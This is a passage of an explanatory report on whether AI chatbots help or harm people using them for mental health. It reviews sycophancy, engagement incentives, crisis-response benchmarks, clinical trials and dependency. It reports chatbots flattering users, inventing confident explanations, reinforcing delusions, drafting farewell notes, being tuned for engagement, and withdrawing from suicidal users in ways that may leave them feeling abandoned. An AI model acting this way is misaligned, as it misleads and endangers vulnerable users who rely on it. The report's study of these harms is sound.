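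### Human-like manner and false intimacy

Evans objects that chatbots' human-likeness makes them seem trustworthy and authoritative. Prinstein added that a chatbot may mirror how a person speaks, which creates a sense of "false intimacy". In Hindustan Times' *The three chatbot behaviors that can drive humans to delusional thinking*, the psychiatrist Marc Augustin describes how mirroring and personalised replies make people feel that they are talking to someone rather than to a system. Allison LoPilato, who helped write the APA's guide to AI advice, said that this can "trick" a person into a sense of alliance and trust.

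Therapists do some of the same things as chatbots. People commonly match each other's phrasing to build rapport, and the APA calls a trusting relationship between patient and therapist one of the most reliable predictors of successful treatment in its advisory. A warm manner is therefore compatible with therapy. The APA objects that the relationship with a chatbot is one-sided, whatever the user feels. A therapist can be hurt, bored or worried by a patient, and can use that reaction to help the patient understand how other people respond to them.

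Cheng and colleagues tested part of this complaint. In one experiment, they wrote the same advice in a warm, human-like style and in a neutral, machine-like one. The style made no significant difference to how much people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship. In another, participants who were told the reply came from an AI trusted it less than those told it came from a person, but it influenced them just as much. Cinoo Lee, one of the researchers, concluded in ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated* that what matters is what the AI tells people about their actions.

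This suggests that making chatbots sound more mechanical, or reminding users that they are machines, would do little to stop bad advice from working. But participants in these two experiments read only one reply. Attachment to a chatbot presumably takes weeks or months to form, and a human-like manner could matter far more over that time.

### Confident mistakes

Evans was particularly worried that chatbots can give wrong information, including about medical conditions, while seeming trustworthy. A language model can write a false sentence as fluently as a true one, so users can't judge accuracy from the tone.

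Mistakes and sycophancy can also occur together. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, reports that more sycophantic replies tended to be less truthful, with a correlation of 0.50 in the newest generation tested. A model that has endorsed a user's belief may then invent evidence for it if asked. If Maya asked why Jess had gone quiet, a chatbot might explain that Jess has an "avoidant attachment style", a psychological term for people who keep their distance. That would sound like expertise, even though the chatbot's only information about Jess is that she hasn't replied for two days.

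Therapists also hear only one side and can be confidently wrong, but over several months they can notice that every friend in a patient's stories ends up as the villain, and a licensing board can discipline them for serious errors. Evans's word "antithetical" describes a chatbot's sycophancy rather than its inaccuracy, because therapists also try to be accurate but try not to be sycophantic. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair", and its agreement influenced those participants more. This combination of agreement and apparent objectivity may be the most worrying for a patient, because she may mistake her own opinion, repeated back to her, for a second opinion.

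### Engagement and money

Bragg said that companies design commercial chatbots to keep people on the platform, and that this is why the chatbots are sycophantic and human-like. Engagement is a different measure from patient care. The APA's advisory compares chatbots with the endless scrolling of social media, and Ishtiaque Ahmed, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, made a similar comparison when speaking to KIOS.

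OpenAI rejected this description in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). It wrote that it does not measure success by time spent, and that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked. But it also wrote that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that they find it useful. That inference can fail with an anxious patient. If Maya asks about Jess every night for a month, she looks like a satisfied user, but her therapist would see a problem. Cheng and colleagues also found that sycophancy made people more inclined to return, so a company that rewards return visits could encourage sycophancy even if it doesn't measure time spent.

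Press reports support part of Bragg's argument. The technology newsletter Platformer reported that engagement fell when OpenAI made ChatGPT less sycophantic, and that the company spent much of the second half of 2025 trying to raise engagement again without repeating the earlier harm. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises a New York Times investigation that found OpenAI had optimised ChatGPT to increase interaction.

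Even so, "hence" goes too far, because sycophancy can arise without commercial pressure. Shapira and colleagues found a bias towards agreement in public reward models that learn from people's choices between replies, with no measure of engagement involved. Seven of the 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested had freely downloadable weights, so anyone can run them without adding to their makers' traffic. Commercial pressure can still explain why a company is slow to fix sycophancy.

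A chatbot company's incentives also depend on how it earns money. A service funded by advertising gains from every extra minute of use, while one that charges a flat monthly fee pays for the computing behind each extra message and mainly needs customers to renew. An employer or health system that buys a mental health chatbot may want its staff or patients to need it less. Therapists who charge by the session also have an incentive to keep patients, but a professional code requires them to put the patient's interest first, and no comparable code binds the makers of general-purpose chatbots.

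### Every chatbot or particular products?

The complaint about engagement concerns particular companies, and sycophancy also depends largely on the product. On the same questions, and with no user profile, the 14 models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested agreed inappropriately between 0.2% and 48% of the time. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI has said that sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6% with GPT-5. Because sycophancy varies so much between models and developers can reduce it, it isn't a necessary part of a chatbot. But every model that Pulipaka and colleagues tested still gave in to pressure in at least a quarter of the scenarios under ordinary instructions.

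Anything that converses fluently will seem somewhat human, but companies add a good deal to this impression with names, avatars, flattery and long memories. The APA wants them to limit some of these features. All current language models also state falsehoods confidently to some degree. A chatbot that picks from replies written by experts avoids inventing facts, but it may not understand what the patient has typed.

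Constant availability is harder to remove by design, and it may be the most important difference for a patient like Maya. If she sees a therapist on Tuesdays, she has to get through the other six days with her doubts, which is part of the treatment. With a chatbot, she can ask for an answer every time the doubt returns. A developer could train it to decline her fifth question about Jess, but Maya could open a different chatbot. Availability was also the Belgian users' most common reason for turning to chatbots, and it may be a good reason for someone who is alone and frightened at night.

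## How do chatbots do when tested on therapy and crisis conversations?

Chatbots released in 2026 almost never encourage suicide when a simulated user is openly in crisis, a clear improvement on models from 2024 and 2025. They still do worse when the user only hints at the danger, and there is little evidence that they can do the rest of a therapist's job. Most peer-reviewed tests cover models that companies have since replaced, so their results may not apply to current ones.

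Researchers usually test chatbots in one of three ways.

| Design | How it works | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted messages | Every chatbot gets the same messages, and raters check the replies against clinical standards | Whether a reply meets a minimum standard, and how products compare | How the rest of the conversation would have gone |
| Simulated patients | A clinician or a second AI model plays a patient over many messages | Whether replies get worse over time, or when the danger emerges slowly | How real patients would behave, or whether they would get better |
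| Blind ratings | Raters judge replies without knowing whether a chatbot or a therapist wrote them | Which replies people find more helpful or caring | Whether the preferred reply would do a patient any good |

The largest tests use another language model to score the conversations, because clinicians can't read tens of thousands of them. Researchers then compare a sample of the model's scores with human scores.

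### When the danger is obvious

*Evaluating the clinical safety of large language models* (Santos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that none of six popular chatbots met clinical standards for crisis response. Rousmaniere was on the research team, and an APA article on AI in therapy, which Sentio summarises, cites the finding. Four psychologists wrote messages so alarming that a therapist would have to stop and consider reporting the danger or intervening. The messages covered threats to the user or others, domestic violence, psychosis, and the abuse or neglect of children and dependent adults.

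Each message opened a new conversation. Raters checked whether the reply named the danger, expressed empathy, encouraged the person to seek help, gave a specific resource such as a crisis line, and invited the person to keep talking. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude 3.7 averaged 0.88, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.67 and DeepSeek R1 0.60. GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 and Grok (the paper gives its version as both 3 and 4) scored below 0.5. GPT-4.1 expressed empathy in every reply but came second to last overall. Grok usually invited the user to say more but never gave a specific resource.

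Santos and colleagues set no pass mark, so their verdict means that no model reliably did all five things. They wrote 68 messages and scored 30 replies per model, but the scores for single behaviours seem to rest on only six replies each, because they are all multiples of one sixth. If so, scores of 0.83 and 0.67 differ by one reply.

Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski judged 29 chatbot apps more harshly in *Performance of mental health chatbot agents in detecting and managing suicidal ideation* (2025). They sent the apps messages that were based on a standard clinical scale and indicated increasing suicide risk. No app responded adequately; 15 were marginal and 14 inadequate. Phone numbers were a large part of the problem. Scienceline reports that 23 of the apps suggested emergency care, but 18 of those first gave numbers for a different country. That is a serious fault in an emergency, but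 it has little to do with therapeutic skill and ought to be fairly easy to fix.

Clinicians also disagree about what a good reply is, so the same reply can pass one test and fail another. Pichowicz told Science in Poland that a chatbot should state explicitly that it cannot help and that the user should seek professional help immediately. ChatGPT did roughly that in some of the replies Santos and colleagues published, and it got no credit for keeping the conversation open. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) argues that a chatbot that withdraws when someone mentions suicide may leave them feeling abandoned and less willing to look for help.

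### When the danger has to be inferred

*Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots with two messages for each of five symptoms: suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations, mania, and obsessive or compulsive behaviour. Some messages only hinted at the danger, for example by following bad news with a factual question that would worry a clinician. A chatbot failed if it simply answered the question.

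GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 models replied appropriately less than 80% of the time, compared with 93% for 16 human therapists. The models did well on mania and scored about 80% on suicidal thoughts, but GPT-4o and the largest Llama model scored only about 45% on delusions. One message came from a person who believed they were dead. Every model asked to hear more, but none said the person was alive, so all of them failed. That may be a little strict, since a therapist might also begin with a question.

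In other ways, the test favoured the models. Moore and colleagues gave them instructions that summarised clinical guidelines, which greatly improved their replies. A patient who opens ChatGPT after an argument is unlikely to give it such instructions.

Other tests found similar weaknesses. In *The Psychogenic Machine*, a 2025 simulation of users with delusions, models offered a safety intervention in about a third of the turns that called for one, and they did significantly worse when the danger was implicit. In a 2025 RAND test described by PsyPost, three chatbots gave inconsistent answers to intermediate-risk questions about suicide. Pichowicz and colleagues tested 29 apps, and poor understanding of escalating risk was one of the most common failures, according to the 2026 review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*

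Somewhat newer models also missed subtle signs. In May 2026, mpathic's *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots* (2026) presented a test of six models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest on suicide risk, and GPT-5.2 avoided harmful replies most consistently. All six did worse on eating disorders. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), 50 clinicians designed the 300 role plays in the suicide test, each 10 to 15 turns long, and the eating disorder test included users who presented their symptoms as dieting, discipline or fitness. AI companies pay mpathic to improve their models, so it has reasons to praise its clients and to find problems it can help fix.

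Chatbots may give teenagers less complete replies when their symptoms are more severe. *Development, Validation and AI Chatbot Evaluation* (2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.5 and two older chatbots in conversations with simulated adolescents. The replies covered more of what clinical guidelines recommend for anxiety than for depression, and more for moderate cases than for severe ones.

Chatbots often give advice before asking enough questions. Four of the six models that Santos and colleagues tested never invited the user to continue. In a Brown University study described in NR Times' *Study reveals ethical risks of using AI for mental health*, three clinical psychologists reviewed simulated counselling chats and found problems including poor collaboration and failure to adapt to the person's circumstances. OpenAI's researchers found in September 2026 that models had improved but still had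 difficulty asking for the right context and judging urgency, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*.

These results give some support to the 94% of psychologists in the APA's survey who said today's chatbots lack the nuance to treat conditions. A chatbot can detect a crisis and still have too little information about the person to choose between comfort, a practical suggestion and an urgent referral.

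### Stigma

Moore and colleagues also tested whether models show prejudice against people with mental illness. They gave each model short descriptions of people with depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or ordinary troubles. They then asked it questions from a national survey of Americans, such as whether it would be willing to work closely with the person or have them as a neighbour.

GPT-4o gave a stigmatising answer 38% of the time, and the largest Llama 3.1 model 75% of the time. No model showed stigma towards people with ordinary troubles, and most showed more towards schizophrenia and alcohol dependence than towards depression. Larger models did not consistently show less stigma.

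Questions about neighbours are hypothetical for a chatbot, so its answers are at best an indirect sign of how it would treat a patient. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that survey answers may not match other behaviour. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o, so the 38% is not a measurement of today's ChatGPT.

### Products sold for mental health

Tests give little reason to expect an app marketed for therapy to do better than ChatGPT. Moore and colleagues tested five commercial therapy chatbots, which responded appropriately to only about half of the messages. The only one from a dedicated therapy platform did worst, at around 40%. Each chatbot was scored on just ten messages, so one reply changes a score by ten percentage points. This makes the ranking unreliable, but overall performance was clearly poor.

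*Mental health app crisis support assessment framework*, published in 2026, scored the crisis features of AI mental health apps out of 65. The average was 24.9, and no app earned a rating of "good". Wysa scored highest, with 40.3, which the researchers rated "adequate". The scores don't measure how useful an app's other features are, such as breathing exercises.

### What changed by 2026

The best evidence of progress comes from Transluce, a San Francisco non-profit that studies how AI models behave. On 31 August 2026 it published results from more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 versions of models released from May 2024 to July 2026. The simulated users showed signs of suicidal thinking, psychosis or mania. Transluce used AI judges to check for 14 behaviours, which it had defined with more than 30 clinical experts, including some from the APA.

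GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of test conversations. The newest models did so in about 2% to 36%, and Transluce found almost no cases in which they endorsed or facilitated suicide. Digital Trends' *AI chatbots are safer than before* reports that Chinese models did worse overall and rarely directed users to human support.

Many of the simulated users were deliberately difficult cases, so the 36% figure doesn't show how often ordinary patients would run into the problem. The comparison between old and new models is more reliable than either percentage because Transluce could test each model with the same user profiles.

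Recent models still helped with creative writing about suicide when the details suggested that users were writing about themselves, and a few helped with farewell notes. Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) reports that a model may urge the user to seek support and supply the requested material in the same reply. GPT-4o had done much the same in Moore and colleagues' test, recommending a mental health professional and then answering the worrying question. A scoring system that only counts good features, like the one Santos and colleagues used, would give credit for the recommendation and deduct nothing for the answer.

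Transluce also compared the consumer apps with the versions that developers build on. The apps showed banners with crisis resources but were otherwise not generally safer. Most evaluators test the developer versions, so this finding makes their results more relevant to patients.

Long conversations remain a problem for some models. In October 2026 the AI company Scale AI published DistressBench, for which 19 clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote 718 dialogues about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. According to UA.News' *Chatbots failed to direct people in crisis to help*, the 25 models tested recognised the distress but offered no useful resources in about 35% of the dialogues, and they did worse in longer ones. 404 Media reports that in an April 2026 study by the City University of New York and King's College London, the safest models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, became more cautious as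 a conversation with a delusional user went on. Grok and Gemini performed worst. Getting worse over time therefore seems to be a weakness of particular models that developers can correct.

### Developers' own tests

OpenAI published its own test in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (September 2026). More than 80 licensed psychologists and psychiatrists helped develop it. Diario TI reports that the test has 1,215 synthetic conversations; just over half are not acute and 28% are emergencies. Two experts independently wrote scoring criteria for each conversation, and a third reviewed them. Good and bad behaviours earn between −10 and 10 points according to their clinical importance, so a harmful passage can cancel out a helpful one.

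The mix of conversations is better than in HealthBench, OpenAI's earlier test of 5,000 health conversations. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) found 332 conversations about mental health in HealthBench. About 89 concerned postpartum depression and 15 concerned a suicidal crisis. Only three concerned psychosis, so a model could have failed all three without any visible effect on its average score.

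But OpenAI designed MentalHealthBench, used its own GPT-5.6 Sol to grade the replies, and published the results. The test is open, so outside researchers can at least rerun it.

OpenAI has also reported that its newer models followed its safety policies in roughly 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. If each reply had an independent 1% chance of failing, a conversation with 20 replies would have a

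1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%

chance of at least one failure. The true figure is probably lower, because failures tend to cluster in the same conversations. Following a company's policy is also a different standard from giving a reply that a clinician would consider good.

These percentages don't show how often chatbots fail in ordinary use. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues examined 20,000 real conversations for *Beyond Simulations* (2026) and found failure rates far below those on test sets. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which sells a mental health chatbot. Their result is still believable, because researchers fill test sets with dangerous messages and most real conversations contain none.

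### Chatbots and therapists side by side

Therapists clearly did better than the models in Moore and colleagues' test, where replies had to meet clinical standards. Chatbots do much better when the public judges them. In a study by Hatch and colleagues, cited by Moore and colleagues, members of the public rated replies to couples therapy scenarios, and GPT-4's were not significantly distinguishable from therapists'. The scenarios do not appear to have included crises. *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, a 2026 paper, notes that users often find chatbots' replies more empathic and helpful than clinicians'.

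These preferences matter because a patient who feels misunderstood may stop talking. But a preferred reply can still be bad treatment. Maya would probably prefer the reassuring reply about her friend. A stranger rating the replies might too, without seeing her ask again the next night.

A chatbot's warm manner can also hide a lack of therapeutic technique. In *Evaluating the Quality of Psychotherapy Conversational Agents*, Sobowale and Humphrey (2025) tested four popular therapy chatbots built on ChatGPT by role-playing patients with depression in June 2024. The chatbots scored between 0.75 and 1 for building rapport and keeping appropriate boundaries, but all four scored 0 for therapeutic approach, which required them to identify a type of therapy and use its techniques.

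Professionals have judged chatbots less favourably than the public has. Moore and colleagues summarise one earlier comparison in which language models behaved more like low-quality therapists than high-quality ones. In another, models followed the guidelines for cognitive behavioural therapy better than human peer counsellors did, but showed less empathy and cultural understanding. This conflicts with the finding that users rated chatbots as more empathic, perhaps because a sympathetic sentence is enough for most readers, while professionals also consider whether it suits the person.

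Researchers can reduce this problem by asking professionals to rate different qualities separately. *CounselBench*, which appeared at a 2026 machine learning conference, involved 100 mental health professionals and included 2,000 expert evaluations. According to USC Viterbi's *Can ChatGPT Be Your Therapist?*, the professionals rated safety, clinical appropriateness, effectiveness and accuracy as well as overall quality.

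Written comparisons also don't test what therapists would notice in person. ChatGPT can't see that a patient looks frail or hasn't showered in days, as the APA article that Sentio summarises points out. A therapist replying to a written scenario can't see it either.

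## Does chatbot use help or harm patients?

Chatbots built for mental health slightly reduce symptoms of depression over a few weeks, according to dozens of randomised trials. Small trials suggest that ChatGPT might do the same. But researchers have hardly tested what happens when someone who already has a therapist adds a chatbot, the situation psychologists described in the APA's survey. As for harm, heavy chatbot users tend to be lonelier and more dependent than light users, and some people have become psychotic during heavy use, but it is rarely clear how much the chatbot contributed.

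### Trials of mental health chatbots

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign people to a treatment or a comparison group, so any differences between the groups at the start are due to chance. A meta-analysis averages the results of many trials. Because trials use different questionnaires, researchers convert each result into an effect size, g, which is the difference between the two groups in standard deviations. An effect size of about 0.2 is small and 0.5 is moderate. A negative g here means the treatment group had fewer symptoms.

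*The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a review of earlier reviews, describes a meta-analysis of 18 trials with 3,477 participants. Chatbots had a small effect on depression (g = −0.26) and a slightly smaller one on anxiety (−0.19). The trials give little support for the review's claim that the result for depression is similar to that of face-to-face therapy. In seven of them, the comparison group was on a waiting list or got nothing, and in five it got books. Only two compared the chatbot with people's usual treatment.

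It is also unclear whether the benefit lasts. In *Navigating AI in Mental Health Care and Psychotherapy*, Brenner, Gutwald and colleagues (2026) note that the same meta-analysis found no substantial effect after three months. But only two of the 18 trials seem to have followed people that long, so the meta-analysis could easily have missed a lasting effect.

A larger meta-analysis is more favourable. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) pooled 29 trials with 5,686 participants and found a larger effect on depression. This may be partly because it included only trials of adults with at least mild symptoms, who have more room to improve. In both meta-analyses the smallest trial had 18 participants and the largest had 1,489, so they almost certainly share some trials and shouldn't count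 as independent confirmations.

| | Meta-analysis of 18 trials | Gong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Depression at the end of treatment | −0.26 | −0.55 |
| Anxiety at the end of treatment | −0.19 | −0.26 |
| Depression at follow-up | No substantial effect at three months | −0.32 |
| Anxiety at follow-up | No substantial effect at three months | −0.19 (could be chance) |

An effect size can be turned into a probability. If symptom scores follow a bell curve, the chance that a randomly chosen chatbot user ends up with fewer symptoms than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group is

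Φ(|g| ÷ √2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With no effect, this is 50%. For depression, it is 57% if g is −0.26 and 65% if g is −0.55. Even on the better estimate, then, the chatbot user would come out worse in about a third of such pairs.

Gong and colleagues rated the certainty of their evidence as low, and as very low for anxiety at follow-up. Participants usually rated their own symptoms and knew whether they had been given a chatbot, so their expectations may have influenced their ratings. In 16 trials, the researchers analysed only people who finished, which left out anyone who quit because the chatbot wasn't helping. Poor methods probably don't explain the whole benefit, though, because the four trials with the lowest risk of bias had the largest average effect on depression (−0.78).

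Results also varied widely between trials. Gong and colleagues estimated that the effect on depression in a new setting could be between −1.23 (a very large benefit) and +0.13 (slight harm). A psychologist therefore can't assume that an untested app will perform like the average one.

Sixteen of the 29 trials used chatbots that follow fixed rules, and the AI-based chatbots did no better. The effects on depression were similar (−0.59 for rule-based chatbots and −0.52 for AI-based ones), but the AI-based chatbots' effect on anxiety was small enough to be due to chance. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots*, a separate meta-analysis, also found an effect on depression (−0.40) but almost none on anxiety (−0.03).

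### Therabot and Kai.ai

Researchers at Dartmouth College developed Therabot, a generative AI chatbot, using dialogues between therapists and patients. For Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, they used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned people to Therabot or a waiting list. Therabot users got daily prompts for four weeks, then kept access without prompts for another four. Their symptoms fell more than those of people on the waiting list at both four and eight weeks, in all three conditions.

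A waiting list is a weak comparison for a treatment. People on it get no attention and know they are missing out, so part of the difference between the groups may come from chatbot users having something to do about their problem. Nicholas Jacobson, one of the researchers, said in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) that the results were comparable to those of "gold-standard cognitive therapy". The trial had no cognitive therapy group, so he was comparing its results with those from studies of other patients.

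The team also supervised the chatbot, which nobody does for a patient who talks to ChatGPT at home. Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. About half of the 210 participants had access to Therabot, so staff stepped in roughly once for every four users.

A much larger trial, published in JAMA Network Open in April 2026, did include treatment by people. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to 12 weeks on an AI platform, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. On the GAD-7, an anxiety questionnaire scored from 0 to 21, the AI group improved 2.17 points more than the therapy group and 2.15 points more than the waiting list. On the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire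 scored from 0 to 27, it improved 1.99 points more than the waiting list. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ between the groups.

If the AI group beat the group therapy and waiting-list groups by practically the same amount, group therapy did no more for the students' anxiety than waiting did. The trial therefore can't show that the platform is as good as a therapy that works. It also didn't test individual therapy, which most of the patients in the APA's survey were presumably having.

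The platform, Kai.ai, also has a human support team that is available at all hours and gets an alert when the system detects acute distress, according to EurekAlert!, which distributes research news. The researchers think conversational AI is probably best as an "adjunct or early intervention tool", according to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI may help reduce anxiety in young adults*.

### Why these results don't carry over to ChatGPT

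Few trials have tested the general-purpose chatbots that most patients probably use. Brenner and colleagues cite a review in which only about 12 of 75 studies (16%) on the clinical efficacy of mental health chatbots involved a large language model of any kind. Heinz and colleagues warn in Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) that nobody has trained existing companion chatbots to treat clinical-level symptoms or evaluated them for that use.

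The amount of use also differs. Participants used Therabot for an average of about six hours in total, while Abhigna Yerabati, who made ChatGPT her therapist, used it for 540 hours. A trial of a brief, supervised programme does not measure the effect of 90 times as much conversation with a product that has no treatment plan or set end.

Trials of mental health apps can also overstate their benefits. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) notes that people use self-directed digital tools far less in real life than in trials, where researchers send reminders. An app that helps people who complete its exercises may do little for someone who opens it only twice.

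General-purpose chatbots could still be better than the products in these trials, because many of those products followed scripts, while a current language model can respond to what a patient wrote. Only trials of general-purpose chatbots can show whether they are better.

### Trials of general-purpose chatbots

The most relevant trial compared ChatGPT with a therapy chatbot and no treatment. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, analysed 147 adults over three weeks. They asked 60 people to talk to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, three times a week for at least ten minutes, and 44 to use ChatMind, an app based on solution-focused therapy. The other 43 only filled in questionnaires.

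Both chatbots reduced depression on the PHQ-9 compared with no treatment, by 0.44 standard deviations for ChatGPT and 0.47 for ChatMind. But on a second depression questionnaire, which also measures how much depression interferes with life, ChatGPT's effect was only 0.12 and could easily have been chance. The effects on anxiety and well-being could have been chance too. Kuta and colleagues had not planned to compare ChatGPT with no treatment as a main test, and they did not adjust the result for the number of comparisons they made.

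ChatMind did not significantly outperform ChatGPT on any measure, but the trial was too small to show that they are equally good. With 44 and 60 people in the two groups, the margin of error on the difference is roughly plus or minus 0.4 standard deviations, about as large as the benefit. The researchers recruited some participants through another app from ChatMind's parent company. If this affected the results, it more likely favoured ChatMind.

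The trial excluded anyone receiving psychiatric treatment, so it can't show how ChatGPT affects the patients in the APA's survey. It also used the now-retired GPT-4o.

Two smaller trials suggest that instructions and structure matter. *Conversational AI Agents for Mental Well-Being*, a 2025 pilot trial, assigned 60 Afghan women to ordinary GPT-4, GPT-4 instructed to be empathetic and sensitive to trauma, or a waiting list. The researchers concluded that the supportive instructions, not the model alone, were critical to the results. Kuta and colleagues had told their participants to treat ChatGPT as a therapy chatbot, which may have made those conversations more therapeutic than usual.

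*GenAI-DBT* (2026) compared three ways for 45 university students to practise mindfulness: a website, a general-purpose chatbot, and a chatbot based on dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches people to handle strong emotions. Students kept up the practice in 71% of weeks with the specialised chatbot, 53% with the website and 42% with the general-purpose chatbot. But in the trial by Kuta and colleagues, people were more likely to complete all their sessions with ChatGPT (38 of 60) than with ChatMind (17 of 44). These trials are too small to settle which kind of chatbot people will stick with, let alone which is better for them.

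### Chatbots added to therapy

There is very little evidence on combining a chatbot with a human therapist. The University of California, Irvine has registered a trial of almost exactly the situation in the survey. The researchers plan to recruit 204 adults in individual therapy who have been diagnosed with or treated for depression or generalised anxiety, according to UC Irvine's trial listing. Syfrah (2025), a website that reproduces trial registrations, lists two groups, one that uses a chatbot such as ChatGPT alongside therapy and one that continues therapy as usual. The researchers will measure anxiety and depression at the start and after four and eight weeks.

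The registration gave 1 January 2026 as the completion date, but in November 2025 recruitment had not begun, and the listing shows no results. If the trial goes ahead with 102 people in each group, it would have only about an even chance of detecting an effect of 0.26, the modest benefit found in the meta-analysis of 18 trials. It also excludes people who have ever been diagnosed with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, or hospitalized for suicidality, so its results wouldn't cover the patients psychologists are likely to worry about most.

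Tulbure, Spătaru and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, gave 19 Romanian students four weekly group counselling sessions and a chatbot built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet to use between sessions. The students had mild or moderate symptoms and no current disorder. Among the 17 who finished, anxiety fell by an average of 3 points on the GAD-7. There was no comparison group, so the improvement could have come from the counselling, the chatbot or the passing of time. The students exchanged a median of only 15 messages with the chatbot in about five weeks, so it is unlikely to account for most of the improvement.

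Tulbure and colleagues also cite a pilot study in which 12 psychiatric inpatients had three to six sessions with ChatGPT during their hospital treatment and reported a better quality of life. In the Therabot trial, nearly 75% of users were getting no other treatment, according to ScienceBlog. That leaves perhaps 25 or 30 people who combined Therabot with other care, too few to show whether the combination was better than either one alone.

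There are good reasons to expect either help or harm. Tulbure and colleagues argue that many people gain little from cognitive behavioural therapy because they don't practise enough between sessions, and a chatbot could help them practise. But a chatbot could give an anxious patient like Maya the nightly reassurance her therapist is trying to reduce. The effect probably depends on what the patient uses the chatbot for, so an average across all patients could hide a benefit for some and harm for others.

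### Dependency

In the APA's survey, 36% of the psychologists whose patients had ongoing chatbot conversations reported some dependency among those patients. Researchers who follow users over time have also found signs of dependency, though mostly among the public rather than patients.

Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran the study together, and each participant who completed it received $100 (*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, 2025). The researchers measured emotional dependence on a scale from 1 to 5, asking how distressed people felt without the chatbot and how much they felt they needed it. After a week, the average was 1.45, close to the minimum.

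People who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, less sociable with other people, and more dependent on ChatGPT at the end of the study, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk, so someone going through a bad month may have talked longer because they were getting lonelier. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT made people lonelier than they would otherwise have been.

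Fang and colleagues assigned the topics at random. People assigned to personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could discuss anything, but less dependent on ChatGPT. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a trial with the same design, in which 43% of the personal conversations were classified as emotional support, compared with about 10% of the open-ended ones. Confiding in a chatbot for five minutes a day therefore doesn't seem to create dependence by itself, at least within a month.

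The chatbot's design may matter more. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports randomised trials with 3,534 people, in which researchers altered the inner workings of AI models to make them seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. Over four weeks, users found the relationship-seeking models less enjoyable, yet showed growing signs of attachment and wanted more AI companionship in future. The models had no discernible benefit for users' psychological or social health. This is better evidence of cause than the link with time spent, because the researchers decided which kind of model each person got. The combination of growing attachment and fading enjoyment also resembles the kind of habit clinicians fear.

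The longest of these studies, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and followed up with 439 of them after an average of 12 months. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so at follow-up. Those who used them more intensively at follow-up spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with other people had lower well-being.

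The pattern fits the idea that chatbots displace human company, but the effect through this route was tiny, at about 0.02 standard deviations of well-being for each standard deviation of use. Because Zhang and colleagues measured later chatbot use, time with other people and well-being in the same follow-up survey, they can't tell whether people saw less of their friends because they were talking to a chatbot or turned to the chatbot after losing touch with their friends. Of the original participants, 63% did not return for the follow-up, and 108 of those who did had stopped using Character.AI, so many people stop using even a companion app.

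Heavy use for mental health is common enough to make the psychologists' reports believable. In *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, 5.5% of the adults under 50 regularly spent hours discussing their mental health with AI. Suppose the same share of patients do so and 36% of them tell their therapist, as in the Belgian survey. A psychologist with 30 patients would then have a

1 − (1 − 0.055 × 0.36)^30 ≈ 45%

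chance of knowing about at least one. Hours of use are not the same as dependency, and the panel's 5.5% is probably too high. Still, the survey's 36% doesn't require dependency to be widespread among patients.

### Delusions

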